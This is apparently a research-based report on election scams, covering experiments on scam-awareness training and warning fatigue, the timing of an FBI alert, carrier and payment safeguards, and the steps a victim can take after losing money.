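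Practice seems to work better than reading. In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to play a 15-minute game about scammers' tactics, view awareness videos and safety tips, or play an unrelated game. Those who played the scam game became the best at spotting scams, and 21 days later they still did better than those given the videos and tips. The researchers didn't retest the unrelated-game group.

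In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), more than 1,300 employees got regular fake phishing emails and immediate feedback, and their susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months. The whole workforce took part, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Voters also don't have an employer that sends them practice donation scams.

A single warning can wear off quickly. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had students phone 48 university staff and ask them to install software from an untrusted website. Of the 26 people counted as unwarned, 12 complied. Among those warned with a leaflet and a reminder card, 1 of 11 complied after one week and 6 of 11 after two weeks. If the FBI's alert faded that fast, it would have stopped working five days before the election. But the groups were tiny, and they weren't fully random because the researchers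 counted people who couldn't remember the warning as unwarned.

How long a warning stays effective may depend on its content. Jensen and colleagues describe an experiment on 895 past fraud victims in which a warning about the same type of fraud as the one later tested lost some of its effect between two and four weeks, while a warning about a different type did not. This is a reason to teach general habits, such as calling back on a known number, as well as listing particular schemes.

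### Do people start to distrust genuine messages?

Tips for spotting scams can also make people distrust genuine messages. Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, asked 1,000 Kenyans to sort text messages into scams and genuine ones. Halfway through, a random half of the participants saw common tips, such as to watch for spelling mistakes, unknown senders and shortened links. The tips raised the share of scams people recognised by 8 percentage points, from a baseline of 69%, but lowered the share of genuine messages they recognised by 7 to 9 points, from 71%. The drop was largest when a genuine message had a feature the tips warned about.

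If 50 of every 1,000 political texts were scams, tips with these effects would help people catch 4 more scams but make them reject about 67 to 86 more genuine texts. In practice, people would probably reject fewer genuine texts than this, because the researchers chose messages that were hard to classify. Ignoring a genuine request for money does a voter little harm, since she can still donate through the campaign's site, but ignoring a genuine letter from an election office could be more serious.

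In *Spot the Scam*, Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) found the same pattern among 214 younger and older Americans. Neither reading about the signs of a scam nor practising on examples made people better at telling scams from genuine emails, but both made them more likely to call any email a scam.

The distrust may not last. In the Indian trial, people were warier of genuine offers immediately after the training, but not 21 days later. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) found that timely lessons increased trust in digital financial services among small businesses in Nigeria.

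In the Kenyan and American experiments, people had to judge messages by their appearance, and the tips included looking for spelling mistakes, which AI can easily remove. Checking a message through an official site avoids much of this problem. A voter who does this can treat every unexpected message the same way and still respond to the genuine ones.

### Was the alert early enough?

The alert came 19 days before the election, which was better than the seven days' notice voters got in 2024 but still late for the voter registration scheme. Federal law lets states close registration up to 30 days before a federal election, and Texas and Georgia close it around then. A Georgian who had filled in a fake form in September and learned of the scheme from the alert could no longer register for November. Early voting had also begun in some states, including Virginia and Minnesota.

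News of the alert took time to spread. The Detroit radio station WJR covered it on 27 October, seven days before the election, which gave its listeners as much notice as the 2024 alert had. By then, Detroit was reporting record early voting.

The timing was better for warning people about fake donation appeals, since campaigns ask for money most urgently in the last weeks. It was also early enough to warn people about an investment pool before the supposed payout. But lookalike campaign shops were already attracting visitors in June. A summer alert with an October reminder would have covered more of the fraud, and there is evidence that reminders help.

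### Safeguards that don't depend on the victim

Some protections work even when a victim believes the scammer. *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) describes one example. When US postal inspectors identify an address that scammers use to collect payments, they hold the envelopes sent there and eventually return them to the victims, even those who still think they have won a prize.

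Mobile carriers try to stop false senders earlier. Since 2023 the main US carriers have blocked bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers unless the sender has registered. Campaigns typically also have to prove their identity through Campaign Verify, a non-profit that checks their election filings and sends a code to the contact details on file. A scammer who only uses a candidate's name shouldn't receive that code, but a registered scam PAC can. Scammers can also avoid the check by using messaging apps or many SIM cards.

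Phone companies have a similar system for calls, but it verifies the caller's right to use a number, not the speaker's identity. It also depends on the company being careful. Lingo Telecom, for example, falsely vouched for the Biden robocall.

Refund rights depend heavily on how the victim paid. Under federal law, credit card customers can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, generally within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. If a shop promises delivery in 12 weeks, that deadline could pass before the customer learns that nothing is coming, although card companies may allow longer. A donor to a fake PAC has a harder case, because she authorised the payment and expected no goods. Federal protection for bank transfers mostly covers payments the customer didn't authorise, so it often doesn't help people tricked into sending money. Pramik recommends credit cards for donations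 and warns that gift cards and payment apps such as Venmo offer no way to recover the money.

Britain goes further and has required banks since October 2024 to refund most customers who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments, but the refunds may also make some customers less careful.

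US brokerages can temporarily hold a withdrawal by a customer aged 65 or over if they reasonably suspect financial exploitation. A hold could protect someone about to put their retirement savings into a campaign investment pool, but it wouldn't help someone who donates $25 by card.

### What to do after a loss

A victim who has paid should first call her bank or card company, using the number on her card, and ask it to stop or reverse the payment. The FBI left this step out of its 2026 alert, which only explains how to report the scam. The alert also drops the FBI's 2024 request to report "as quickly as possible", although the chance of recovering money falls as the thief moves it between accounts.

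After that call, the next steps depend on what the scammer obtained:

- If she gave her Social Security number or similar details, she should freeze her credit with Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. This is free and makes it much harder to borrow in her name. The FTC's IdentityTheft.gov provides a recovery plan.
- If she entered a password, she should change it everywhere she uses it.
- If she filled in a fake registration form, she should check her registration through vote.gov, because the scammer won't have registered her.

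She should save the messages, any voicemail, the web address and the payment receipt, then report the scam to IC3 or an FBI field office. For a scam PAC, AARP suggests asking the field office for its election crimes coordinator.

She should also expect another scammer to offer to recover her money for a fee, as happened to Ann Bratton after she bought fake Trump cards. The scammer may claim to work for IC3, but IC3 doesn't contact people who file complaints.
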